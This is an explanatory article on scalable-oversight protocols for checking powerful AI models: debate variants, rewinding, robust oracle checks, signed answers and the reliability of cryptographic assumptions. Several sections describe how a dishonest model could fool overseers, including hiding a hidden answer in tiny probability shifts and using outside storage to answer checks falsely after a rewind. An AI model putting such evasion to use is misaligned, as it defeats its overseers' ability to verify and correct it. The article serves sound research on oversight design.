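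*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the challenger give the defender related problems with solutions the challenger has secretly planted. In the RSA-2048 case, the challenger might multiply two large primes and ask the defender to find them. A defender that failed would show that it couldn't reliably search its own ranges for factors. But a defender with unlimited computing power would pass, and the honest challenger still wouldn't know which range to dispute, so this remedy works only if the liar's computing power is limited.

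### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the honest side to locate the flaw. They first published the idea in 2025, but the main theorem contained an error, which they corrected in July 2026. One model, the prover, defends an answer by splitting the question into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

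1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimator's probability favours its answer.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply that its earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If it was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses points.
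4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
5. At the lowest level, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities, and the prover gains or loses points by comparison with that.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. It also says that exactly one is false, which fits its view that the whole claim is false. The prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges the subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, for an average of

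0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

In ordinary recursive debate, a dishonest debater benefits when nobody can find the error in its argument. In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities, so it gains nothing from an argument that confuses both sides.

### Which true arguments can win?

Under the new rules, a dishonest estimator could cast doubt on an honest prover's correct proof. Suppose the proof has 99 steps, all of which must hold. The estimator could claim that exactly one step is wrong, say it can't tell which, and give each step about a 99% chance of being correct. Its claim implies that the whole proof fails, even though its probability for each step is only about one percentage point too low.

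Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρ × ε of changing, however the errors are correlated. The 99-step proof has a ρ of 99, because errors that each have a 1 in 99 chance of occurring can be arranged so that one of them always occurs.

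An argument from many studies can be much more stable. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 studies supported the drug, one flawed study could reverse the majority, and ρ would be 50. A prover defending a large piece of software could make its case more stable by supplying many tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one.

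The estimator can beat a lying prover whether or not the argument is stable. Stability is needed only for true answers to win, so a prover that knows the truth but has only an unstable argument for it will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

### How much the honest estimator must spend

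For a debate with d levels, the theorem guarantees two things. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is ρ-stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, even against an estimator of unlimited size. And for any given prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average score to

(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin that the estimator can reduce by using more compute.

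If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039 points. A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly earns at most about 0.0031 points plus η. Training would favour the honest prover only if η is smaller than the gap of about 0.0008.

To achieve this, the estimator needs on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

operations, each of which may involve running the prover. Here q is the number of subclaims at each level and n is the length of the question. The part that depends on q is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. Making η smaller than 0.0008 multiplies the total by more than a million.

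The multiplier on the prover's compute doesn't grow with the prover's size, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the two sides' efforts comparable. But the estimator's budget still has to grow in proportion to the prover's, so if a lying prover becomes ten times larger, the honest estimator may need ten times as much compute. The theorem gives no finite budget for an estimator facing an unbounded prover. The dishonest side can safely have more computing power only when it is the estimator.

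The proof also doesn't provide a way to train the estimator. It constructs one by repeatedly comparing the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which in general would take exponential computing power to obtain. The resulting estimator is small enough to run, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The estimator is also tailored to one prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update to the prover. The guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so a liar might still do well on a particular one.

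### Choosing the disputed claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a protocol that removes the need for an estimator larger than the liar. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. The challenger then calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the conclusion to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

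In the example of the 99 studies, if the defender counts 66 as support and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, so a challenger who picks one at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a wrong one. If ρ is at most 4 at each of three levels, a single debate exposes the liar with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. Running 293 debates raises this to at least 99%, and each debate uses one human judgement. If the argument splits into 99 parts at each level, checking every claim at the bottom would take 970,299 judgements.

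Computing power doesn't help the defender once its answers are fixed, as in the auditor's random checks of invoices. The challenger doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, but it must understand how they fit together well enough to calculate the odds to use when it picks one at random. An honest defender with a stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject a claim. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does.

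This protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover–estimator debate, and Li and colleagues prove that it can't do much better without more information about how people judge. If the challenger and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts, they need at least on the order of ρ^d questions between them. When all 99 subclaims must hold, ρ is 99, and drawing subclaims at random takes as much work as checking them all. Both obfuscated and honest arguments of that kind lose. The classical results that avoid such limits require access to the oracle's code, which nobody has for human judgement.

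### An honest winner can have another aim

A debater may also influence the judge in ways that don't affect the verdict. For example, a defender could truthfully argue that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers vary and the defender reports a probability at each step. In the paper's scenario, the defender adjusts every report slightly up or down to reveal the answer to a second, hidden question.

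When K is 1, the defender can shift each report by nearly 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, and hardly affect the verdict. Its chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the procedure itself ends in "yes". But the information it reveals grows at least in proportion to

(size of the shift)² × (number of steps)

until it reaches a fixed share of what there is to know. With shifts of 1/2,400, this product reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. A long debate can therefore reveal a good deal about the hidden question without a single report that the challenger could successfully dispute.

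Rewarding the winner leaves a debater free to choose any argument that would win. More computing power can increase this freedom, because a debater that estimates the true probabilities more precisely can shift its reports closer to the limit without accidentally crossing it.

Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy that lets the challenger object to a steady drift across many steps. A defender who makes a correct claim without shifts still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. In the example above, a window of 256 steps would be enough to catch shifts of 1/2,400. Catching smaller shifts would require a longer window and more work from the judge, though such shifts also take longer to reveal anything.

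### What each protocol assumes

A critic who gives a lying prover unlimited computing power can defeat the guarantee of prover–estimator debate. A critic of doubly-efficient debate should instead argue that the full record would be too long for the honest debater to write. A critic of Li and colleagues' protocol can object that the honest defender has no stable argument for a true claim. All of these protocols also rely on human judges to answer the final, simple question correctly, or at least to be right on average.

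| Protocol | Liar | Honest debater | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate as proposed in 2018 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Works in polynomial time |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Unlimited | Can carry out the whole procedure in steps that people could check | Checks one step, with a number of human judgements that doesn't grow with the procedure's length |
| Prover–estimator debate, lying prover | Has a fixed budget | An estimator with a large multiple of the prover's budget | Compares one estimate with human judgement in each of many debates |
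| Prover–estimator debate, lying estimator | Unlimited | A prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument | As above |
| Li and colleagues, lying defender | Unlimited | A challenger that can calculate the argument's sensitivity and draw at random | Uses one human judgement per debate, in a few times ρ^d debates |
| Li and colleagues, lying challenger | Unlimited | A defender that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument | As above |

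## Can an overseer check an unbounded model without a truthful opponent?

Debate works only if at least one debater is honest. An overseer who distrusts every available model may not have an honest debater, and two copies of a dishonest model might support the same lie. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also doubt that rival models would have equal abilities. They ask whether an overseer could check a single model without an opponent. The overseer can do this for some kinds of claim, even if the model has unlimited computing power.

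### Proofs that a computer can check

The easiest claims to check come with a certificate, which is evidence that anyone can verify without trusting its source. If a model outputs the claim that 8,051 isn't prime, it can also output the factors 83 and 97, and the overseer only has to multiply them.

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical statement. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

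The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper to read, only code written in Lean. The code was 17 million lines long, far more than a person could review.

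A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The community used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before the certification:

1. **Is the statement right?** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the project that put it there. Alpöge therefore couldn't word it to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) notes.
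2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. **Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes on the whole proof. Lean's own checker checked all 175,187 modules and rejected none.

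Unlimited computing power wouldn't help a model get a false theorem past a sound checker, because a false theorem has no valid proof. But an unbounded model could find any bug in the checker and write a "proof" that exploits it. Using several independent checkers makes this harder, since the same "proof" would have to exploit a bug in each.

The overseer also has to state the claim formally and correctly. Mathematicians have long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but nobody has a formal definition of "the diamond is still in the room". Even a claim that can be formalized may be stated incompletely. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists, together with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the developer forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input.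 More computing power makes a model better at finding such gaps, so a critic of a scheme based on formal proofs should usually look for flaws in the statement being proved.

### Why human judgement is harder to check

Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes long legal contracts. To train it, developers need to know whether every passage is right, and only a person can judge that. A lawyer would take far too long to read a whole contract for each training label.

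If the claim involved only ordinary computation, an overseer could check one model without a second debater to expose cheating. Theorists have known since the early 1990s that an unbounded prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, such as which player can force a win in Hex, and that a cheating prover almost always fails.

The method turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also work for other numbers, so the verifier can ask for the value when x is 5 and y is 3. Such questions expose lies because two different polynomials rarely agree. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most 100 agree on at most 100 numbers, so checking one number drawn at random from a million reveals the difference at least 99.99% of the time.

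This method doesn't work when part of the computation is a person's opinion, because it requires evaluating the computation at values other than 0 (no) and 1 (yes). A lawyer can say whether a clause is fair with or without a time limit, but not whether it is fair when "has a time limit" equals 5.

A result relativizes if it still holds when the model and the overseer can both consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The 2018 result on debate relativizes, but the classical result for a single prover doesn't. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as saying that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The reason is that overseers can ask people questions but can't write human judgement out as a formula. The requirement is a rule of thumb, and it matters less if the judge is a program whose code the overseer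 has.

### One altered answer in a million

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no method can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle with random answers. For any t, there are t-step computations that an overseer can't reliably check with far fewer than t questions to the oracle, even if the overseer can exchange messages with the model or has much more time for other computation.

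For example, a model might ask an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. It can lie by reversing the answer to one question, chosen at random, and otherwise acting as an honest model would. Its messages are then the same as those of an honest model whose oracle really gave the reversed answer, so the overseer can detect the lie only by asking the oracle that question. An overseer who asks 1,000 of the million questions has a 0.1% chance of doing so.

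Telling this lie takes almost no more computation than answering honestly. Barbara and colleagues so prove that their result holds even if the overseer only needs protection against provers with limited resources. This means a builder can't always rescue a scheme by assuming a weaker model.

### Claims that survive some wrong answers

The model in this example succeeds because a single altered answer changes the result. Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility by excluding such cases. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A majority vote can be robust in this sense, although counting odd and even answers isn't. If 700,000 of a million people answer yes, a liar has to change at least 200,000 answers, or 20%, to reverse the majority.

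To check a robust computation, the overseer has the model record every question it asks the oracle and every answer. The overseer then checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The classical methods work for this step because it no longer involves the oracle. The overseer also checks that the answers are genuine by putting a random sample of the questions to the real oracle. If a false result requires more than 10% of the answers to be wrong, 44 random checks will find no wrong answers less than 1% of the time.

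As in the audit of invoices, the model must not be able to change its answers once it knows the sample. The overseer can't just read the whole record first, because that could take as long as the computation. Chen and colleagues solve this in two ways, with different assumptions about the liar:

- **Against an unbounded model**, they use proofs in which the overseer reads only a few entries of the record. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the model first sends short checksums of its answers, which stop it from substituting a slightly different list later.
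- **Against a bounded model**, they use a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the whole record. A bounded model can't find a second record with the same fingerprint, but an unbounded model could.

Protecting against an unbounded model takes more work. Suppose a million questions that don't depend on one another are part of a circuit 100 layers deep, which still works if 1% of the answers are wrong. If the overseer asks roughly 100 questions, the first method takes on the order of a million steps and the second on the order of 100, ignoring constants and input length.

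Chen and colleagues also cover oracles that behave like low-degree polynomials. A database can be encoded this way, and the overseer then needs to ask only one question, even if the computation isn't robust. But this protocol works only against bounded provers, and there is no reason to think that human judgement behaves like a low-degree polynomial.

### Is it reasonable to assume robustness?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

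Redundancy protects against scattered human errors, but not always against a liar who chooses which answers to change. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, all of which must be acceptable, and five people judge each one. A liar can hide one bad passage by changing three of the 5,000 verdicts. That is 0.06% of the verdicts, compared with 0.1% if one person had judged each passage. The overseer therefore needs more random checks than it would with one judge per passage.

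The contract is Chen and colleagues' own example, and many safety questions resemble it. Whether a program contains a backdoor, or whether any step of a plan is dangerous, can depend on a single answer. Robustness is more reasonable to assume for questions about overall quality or conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

Random checks also can't catch a mistake that most people share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, treats such errors as a weakness of debate, and checking a single model against the same people's judgments doesn't remove that weakness.

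### Rewinding the model

Unlike someone questioning a person, an overseer who runs a model on their own computer can save its entire state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different question, and the model won't remember the first one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check robust computations without trusting any model and without cryptography.

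In outline, the overseer and the model do the following:

1. The overseer reads the description of the computation once and stores a summary, which also works for later inputs.
2. The model carries out the computation and records every intermediate value and every answer from the oracle. It encodes the record so that two different records would differ in a large share of places, but it doesn't send the result.
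3. The overseer saves a snapshot of the model.
4. To read one place in the encoded record, the overseer restores the snapshot and asks for it. The overseer repeats this for each place they need.
5. From these few places, the overseer checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
6. The overseer picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers and compares them with the real oracle's answers. A single mismatch is enough to reject the claim.

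Restoring the snapshot before each question commits the model to one record, because the model always starts in the same state and its reply can depend only on the question. Its replies to all possible questions are therefore fixed, as if it had printed the record before the overseer chose what to read. An unbounded model could work out the best possible false record, but it would have to do so before the overseer chose the random sample.

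Guan and colleagues' main theorem covers an ε-robust computation with n input bits, m output bits and S logic gates, whose questions to the oracle are short. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it guarantees the following:

- An honest model always convinces the overseer. A dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, succeeds with a probability of at most 1/3.
- After the first step, which takes about n + m + S operations, the overseer needs about n + m + 1/ε operations per claim and asks the oracle about 1/ε questions.
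- The honest model needs about n + m + S + 1/ε operations, so proving the result takes little more work than computing it, apart from the constant.

The 1/3 is the sum of three risks. The overseer may miss that the record doesn't support the output (at most 1/12), may recover the wrong entries from it (at most 1/12), or may draw a sample without any false answers (at most 1/6). (ln 6)/ε checks are enough to keep the last risk within its limit, which means six checks if ε is 0.3. Repeating the procedure 26 times reduces the total risk to less than one in a trillion.

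Rewinding doesn't help the overseer check the count of odd and even answers. If the model reversed one answer before the snapshot, it would give the same false record after every rewind, and the overseer would still have to find that answer among a million.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guessed the digit from only six bright pixels of an image and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and reported whether most of the guesses matched a given digit.

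They ran this on 50 images, with between 256 and about 67 million (2^26) questions per computation. The table shows medians, with times given as multiples of the time it takes to run the computation directly.

| Questions in the computation | Questions the overseer asks | Direct running time | Overseer's time | Model's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
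| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
| About 4.2 million | 76 | 953 microseconds | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| About 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of questions the overseer asks depends on how robust the computation is, so it hardly changes as the computation gets longer. In a typical case, about 31% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result. If that many were wrong, the chance that 77 random checks would find no wrong answer is 0.69^77, or less than one in two trillion.

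For small computations, the overseer would finish much sooner by running them directly. The overseer starts to save time at about seven million questions, and at 67 million takes only an eighth as long as a direct run. These times understate the benefit in realistic cases, because the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance. If a person took five minutes to give each answer, 80 answers would take less than seven hours, and 67 million would take more than 600 years.

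However, the task doesn't need the protocol. Guan and colleagues admit that an overseer could estimate this majority without the model by sampling about as many sets of pixels. The protocol is necessary only when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and the experiment did neither. The researchers also selected images for which the computation was robust.

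Another difficulty is that the overseer rejects a claim after a single mismatch. The honest model in the experiment had access to the oracle's real answers. A language model would have to predict what people would say, and if it were wrong 1% of the time, an overseer making 77 checks would reject its claim 54% of the time. The overseer could probably allow a few mismatches safely, because an honest model with that error rate would average fewer than one mismatch over 77 checks, while a liar who had to falsify 31% of the answers would average about 24.

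### A limit on memory instead of computing power

Rewinding allows the model unlimited computation and memory, and requires only that restoring the snapshot erases everything the model has learned since. Guan and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee fails if a cheating model has storage outside the snapshot.

The reason is that a model with such storage no longer has to answer every question from one record. It might store the overseer's earlier questions and use them to work out whether the overseer was checking the calculation (step 5) or sampling the oracle's answers (step 6). It could then give false answers that support its result in step 5 and true answers in step 6. This takes very little computation, so even a weak model could do it.

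A model with internet access could also use a web page as outside storage, leaving a message there and reading it after being restored. A clock that keeps running would let it estimate roughly how much had happened since the snapshot. The human judges could also serve as memory if the model can consult them and they remember what it asked before. The proof rules this out by assuming that the oracle's answers never depend on earlier questions. Many AI agents save notes between sessions, so an overseer would have to restore the notes along with the model or remove them.

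A limit on memory has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because a better algorithm can make a task feasible on the same hardware but can't recover a note that no longer exists. The overseer can check the memory limit by finding out what the machine is connected to, without needing to know how capable the model is. However, a critic who imagines an unbounded model should assume that it will find any flaw in the software that isolates it, so the overseer would do better to run the check on a machine with no network connection and no storage that survives a restore.

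The overseer also controls how many attempts the model gets. Many practical proof systems produce a file that anyone can check later, so a cheating prover can privately try one false proof after another until one passes. Designers therefore aim to make this take about 2^128 operations, which is too many for a bounded prover but not for an unbounded one. When the overseer rewinds the model, the model gets only one attempt per run, and the overseer sees every failure. Guan and colleagues therefore accept a chance of roughly one in a trillion that a false proof passes on any one attempt. They converted an existing proof system, Flock, to use rewinding, and its prover ran about twice as fast.

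Random questions remain essential. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) shows a further limit on public checks that use no randomness, even when the computation is robust.

### Answers that carry a signature

Robustness and rewinding become unnecessary if the oracle signs its answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes signed answers for cases in which the overseer mustn't see the underlying data. For example, an employer may need to know whether someone is fit to work at heights but has no right to read their medical records. The paper proves that no method can provide this privacy for every computation that uses an oracle, even if the overseer has far more time than the computation takes, and debate doesn't solve the problem either.

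Signatures make this possible. A physician signs each medical question and answer together, and anyone can later confirm the signature without asking the physician. Checking that the physician gave an answer is then an ordinary computation, so the model can prove that all the signatures are valid and that the answers lead to its conclusion. The employer checks a short proof and learns nothing else about the records.

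This also works for computations that aren't robust. The model would have to forge a signature to reverse one answer in a million. But an unbounded model could do that and could also defeat the hash functions in the proof, so the scheme protects only against bounded models. Even then, it relies on hardness assumptions that AI may weaken.

The overseer also has to trust whoever or whatever signs the answers to sign only genuine ones and keep the signing key secret. The signer could be tamper-resistant hardware for a database, or the laboratory that runs the experiment for a physical one. Chiesa and colleagues present this approach as an alternative to trusting an opponent in debate or assuming a robust computation.

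Signatures have another drawback when the oracle is a person. In debate, the models can predict most human judgements, but a prediction isn't signed, so a computation with a million human judgements would need a person to make and sign all of them. Signatures would therefore save the employer's time but not the physician's. This makes signed answers more useful for databases and automated experiments than for reducing the human judgement that oversight requires.

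## Can overseers rely on problems that no model is able to solve?

Digital signatures and ordinary encryption protect an overseer only while some computation is too hard for the model. A critic can suppose that the model breaks them with a bigger computer or a better algorithm. A bigger computer is easy to rule out, because it would have to be trillions of times more powerful than anything developers use today. But a better algorithm is a serious possibility, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems found several that experts had thought unlikely or impossible.

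### Trying every key

Suppose an overseer encrypts a list of test questions with a 128-bit key, and the critic says that the model tries every key. There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations (about 2^86) to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Even if testing a key took a single operation, a model with that much compute could test only about one key in 3.4 trillion.

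If developers doubled this compute every year, they would need about 42 years to reach 2^128 operations. The overseer could offset that growth by switching to a 256-bit key, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^128 and adds little work for anyone who has the key.

A better algorithm can reduce the number of steps needed to solve a problem, which better hardware can't do. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a user picks a secret number, adds a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times by a special rule, and publishes the resulting point. Finding the number from the point is called the discrete logarithm problem. The widely used curve P-256 allows about 2^256 secret numbers, but a method called Pollard's rho finds the right one in about 2^128 steps, according to ecdlp.live's public contest for breaking such curves, *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* Designers have long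 known about this method and chose the size of the curve to allow for it.

Overseers can't account for a method that nobody has found yet. If such a method needed only 2^86 steps of one operation each, the compute of a single training run would be enough to break a P-256 key. A critic who proposes a failure in which the model breaks a key must therefore claim that the model knows such a method.

### The hypothesis that AI refuted

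The history of a puzzle called 3-SAT bears on how plausible that claim is. For 27 years, many computer scientists believed in a limit on algorithms for this puzzle. It has n switches and a list of conditions, each of which mentions three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps.

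Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n switches needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra switches would double this minimum. Under the strong version, which concerns conditions that mention more than three switches, no algorithm can stay much faster than trying every setting as the conditions get longer.

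Both are false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves such puzzles in roughly

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any c that a defender of the hypothesis might choose. Theorists call such a running time subexponential. OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean of a slightly weaker bound, which is enough to refute both versions. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that a Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input.

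In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow called the strong hypothesis "quite strong" and admitted that nobody could be completely confident in it, but thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. The hypothesis stood for ten years before it was disproved. An overseer who relies on similar expert opinion today should expect it to hold for less time, because AI systems can now try far more ideas than people could.

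Even so, a critic can't assume that a model will find a fast method for every problem. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the company's AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried.

### What the refutation leaves standing

Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding k people who all know one another in a group of n. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been true, checking every set of k people would have been close to the best possible method. That conclusion may still be correct, but the hypothesis no longer supports it. An overseer who had based a time limit on a result like this would need another reason to trust the limit.

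No one has proved whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A subexponential algorithm can still be far slower than a polynomial one. When n is 10,000, an algorithm that takes 2^(√n) steps needs 2^100, or about 10^30, while one that takes n^3 steps needs 10^12.

The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Programmers can translate any of these problems into 3-SAT, but the translation often adds many switches. For example, the best known method for choosing some of 100 numbers so that they add up to a given total takes about 2^50 steps. If translating that problem produced 10,000 switches, an algorithm that needed only 2^(n/10) steps for n switches would still take 2^1,000. Computational Complexity points out that a subexponential method for all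 of NP would require a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT than OpenAI's.

One consequence bears directly on oversight. The researcher Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that if a program can check a proposed answer in T steps, a model can find an answer that passes in

2^(T × (log log T)^3 / √(log T))

steps, again leaving out constants. This covers almost any automatic check, and it grows more slowly than the 2^T that trying every answer could take. But the saving starts absurdly late. If the logarithms are in base 2 and the missing constant is 1, the formula beats 2^T only once T is a number with about 600 million binary digits.

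The 3-SAT algorithms have the same weakness. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that its algorithm tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle large enough to benefit. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's algorithm but still estimated that it would begin to help with general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) switches.

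So a critic can't use either algorithm to explain how a model would break a real safeguard. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow even predicts that no version will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such puzzles. The refutation is better evidence about people's judgement than about models' power, because a widely held belief about what algorithms can't do turned out to be wrong. Other beliefs of the same kind therefore deserve less confidence.

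### Are elliptic curves still safe?

Two days after OpenAI's release, researchers including Akshima and Eike Kiltz published *A Subexponential Time Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm* (2026), which builds on the 3-SAT results. Guan and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to check models by rewinding them, which needs no cryptography, rather than trust assumptions that AI is putting "under increasing scrutiny".

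A cryptosystem can remain usable despite a subexponential attack. Such attacks on RSA, an older kind of public-key cryptography, have existed for decades, and engineers responded by making RSA keys longer. An RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to be as secure as a 256-bit curve. The new attack on curves relies on algorithms that help only with impossibly large puzzles, so it gives no reason to think that anyone can break a 256-bit curve.

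A discovery might make it possible to solve problems that overseers had assumed no model could solve. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about unpublished findings that affect some cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of classified systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The agencies said that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but didn't say which methods were affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain are staying quiet.

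Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He infers this from the NSA's request that operators list the systems that use certain methods, which include every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521 but do not include RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys. The experts in Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, although they too advise companies to switch quickly.

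Hurst's objection weakens Valsorda's main argument but doesn't explain why the NSA also approved a hybrid method, which combines a 256-bit curve with a post-quantum scheme. The NSA had always recommended against such hybrids. Valsorda takes the approval as a sign of haste, because the hybrid is the most widely available option.

P-384 might be good enough for a while, even if someone found a better attack. Suppose an attack reduced the exponent by a third. Breaking P-256 would then take about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, few enough to be within the range of a training run. Breaking P-384 would take 2^128 steps instead of 2^192, about as many as P-256 was supposed to require. Nobody has published such an attack, and a real one might weaken the two curves by different amounts.

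### A secret that was easier to guess than it looked

A model can also find a secret without solving the hard problem that protects it. For example, Claude recently traced the seeds in the US curve standard to a computer's clock. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that some cryptographers had suspected a trick because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator.

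Each seed has 160 bits, so there are about 1.5 × 10^48 possible values. Valsorda offered a bounty for an explanation of the published seeds, and three years passed before anyone claimed it. Anthropic reported that Claude found the answer in less than half an hour.

Anyone who guesses that the starting value came from the clock has to check only the seconds of 1997 and 1998, or roughly 2^26 values. Existing algorithms and ordinary hardware were enough to try them. People had failed because they were looking for the wording of a joke. The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for which ones the NSA left out.

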